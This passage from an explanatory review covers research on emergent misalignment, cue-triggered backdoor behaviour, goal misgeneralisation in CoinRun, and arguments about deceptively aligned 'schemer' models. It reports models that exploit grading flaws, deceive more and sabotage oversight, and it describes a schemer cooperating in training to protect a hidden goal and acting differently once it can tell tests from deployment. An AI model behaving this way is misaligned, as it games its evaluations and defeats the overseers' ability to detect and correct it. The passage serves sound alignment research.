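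These results also complicate the conclusion Betley and colleagues drew from their main control, in which they presented the same insecure code as material for teaching security and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version misbehaves when the question mentions an educational purpose. Prompts similar in form to Tan and colleagues' instruction can also bring the misbehaviour back, even when their content is harmless.

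### How much of this carries over to current assistants

The CoinRun agents started from random weights and learned one game. Their behavior shows that an agent can be trained with a correct reward and play well without learning the intended goal. It is weak evidence about which goals an assistant would learn, because pretraining changes which features a model tends to use and includes a great deal of text about what people want. The developer's remedy may also be harder to apply to an assistant. Moving the coin worked because the researchers knew that position was the problem, and developers may not know which feature is the problem in an assistant.

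The fine-tuning experiments start with real assistants, but developers don't normally train an assistant only on thousands of bad answers. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues that was closest to ordinary development, models learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more. So broad misalignment may be uncommon in practice, but narrower worrying changes do occur.

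Evidence from human-written text is mixed. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from such data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and found that both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. If even the most upvoted answers have this effect, part of it probably comes from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training rather than from the model learning to play a villain.

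Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, but it is realistic in one respect: it mixes bad examples with far more good ones, as would happen in a real training set. In their experiments, training on this mix produced models that passed the standard test. It is therefore unsafe to infer from a clean test that an assistant has no condition under which it behaves badly, though the experiments don't measure how many assistants have one. GPT-4o and the other models in these studies are also well behind current models, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to current ones.

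### Simplicity, counting and schemers

The dispute over advanced systems is about a goal that no training example can reveal. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes three kinds of model that could all perform perfectly in training. One has the goals its developers intended, and another tries to find out what the developers want and do it. The third has some other goal and cooperates to keep training from changing that goal. Hubinger calls the third kind deceptively aligned, and Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls it a schemer. Hubinger argues that because all three behave alike in training, the training procedure's inductive bias determines which one developers get.

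Part of Hubinger's argument concerns the order in which a model learns. Early in training, a rough goal such as "go right" already earns most of the reward, so improving it brings smaller and smaller gains. Learning about the world continues to increase reward, and eventually this includes learning about the training process itself. The model may therefore learn what its developers reward before its own goals match it. It can then earn more reward by acting on what it has learned, even if its own goals remain different. Hubinger assumes that the intended goal is complicated and that the order of learning affects the final result. As evidence that the path of training can matter, he cites the hundred BERTs, which scored equally but learned different rules.

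If training always ends at the simplest model that fits, whatever path it takes, the result depends on which kind of model is simplest. Schemers might be simpler because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model needs one particular goal, which may take more to specify. Carlsmith does not find this very persuasive, because the difference in simplicity seems small. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language where likely models have short descriptions, then calling schemers simple just restates the claim that they are likely.

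Carlsmith puts more weight on a counting argument. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to cooperate during training, but only a few specific goals would make it cooperate for the right reasons. In this sense, more of the models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers. On a strict version of the argument, training will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, on which the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it.

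Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives essentially random answers to the rest, and since there are 19,999 possible sums, it gets about one in 19,999 right. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

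Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of network scored 98.5% after ordinary training, so training evidently doesn't select at random among the functions that fit.

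The same objection applies to the no-free-lunch theorems, and it defeats the strict counting argument. That argument's result also depends on whether one counts functions, goals or sets of weights. But the objection does not show that training favours the intended goal. We know that networks avoid memorisation because held-out tests would have revealed it, whereas a schemer would pass those tests. The CoinRun agents also generalised well to new levels like those in training, yet they ran past the coin when it was moved.

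### The premises that experiments can reach

The CoinRun result directly supports the premise that several goals can earn the same reward. It is also evidence against training picking one of them at random, since agents trained with different seeds all moved to the right. Together with the yellow gem and the villain features, it fits the view that training tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn from the model's starting point. This gives no particular reason to expect schemers, because "go right" was an easy goal that an agent could follow without knowing anything about training.

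Belrose and Pope also dispute that a model has a separate goal that one could count or swap. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people describe these as a goal when that is useful. The CoinRun actor and critic followed different substitutes for the coin, which fits this view better than it fits a single goal stored in one place. But the CoinRun agents were small, and a more capable system might be more unified.

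Another of their arguments is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it has escaped supervision. The models trained by Dubiński and colleagues weaken this argument, because merely asking them for a different answer format changed their behaviour a great deal. However, these models' training data paired the bad behaviour with a cue, and a schemer would have to learn to behave badly only on a cue without any examples of doing so.

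None of these experiments tests whether training gives a model a long-term goal of its own, or whether the model would then cooperate to protect that goal. More varied training removed the wrong goal in CoinRun because some levels rewarded the two goals differently, but by definition no training situation does this for a schemer. Adding behavioural tests runs into the same difficulty. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of such tests can verify that a model is aligned if the model can tell the tests from real use.
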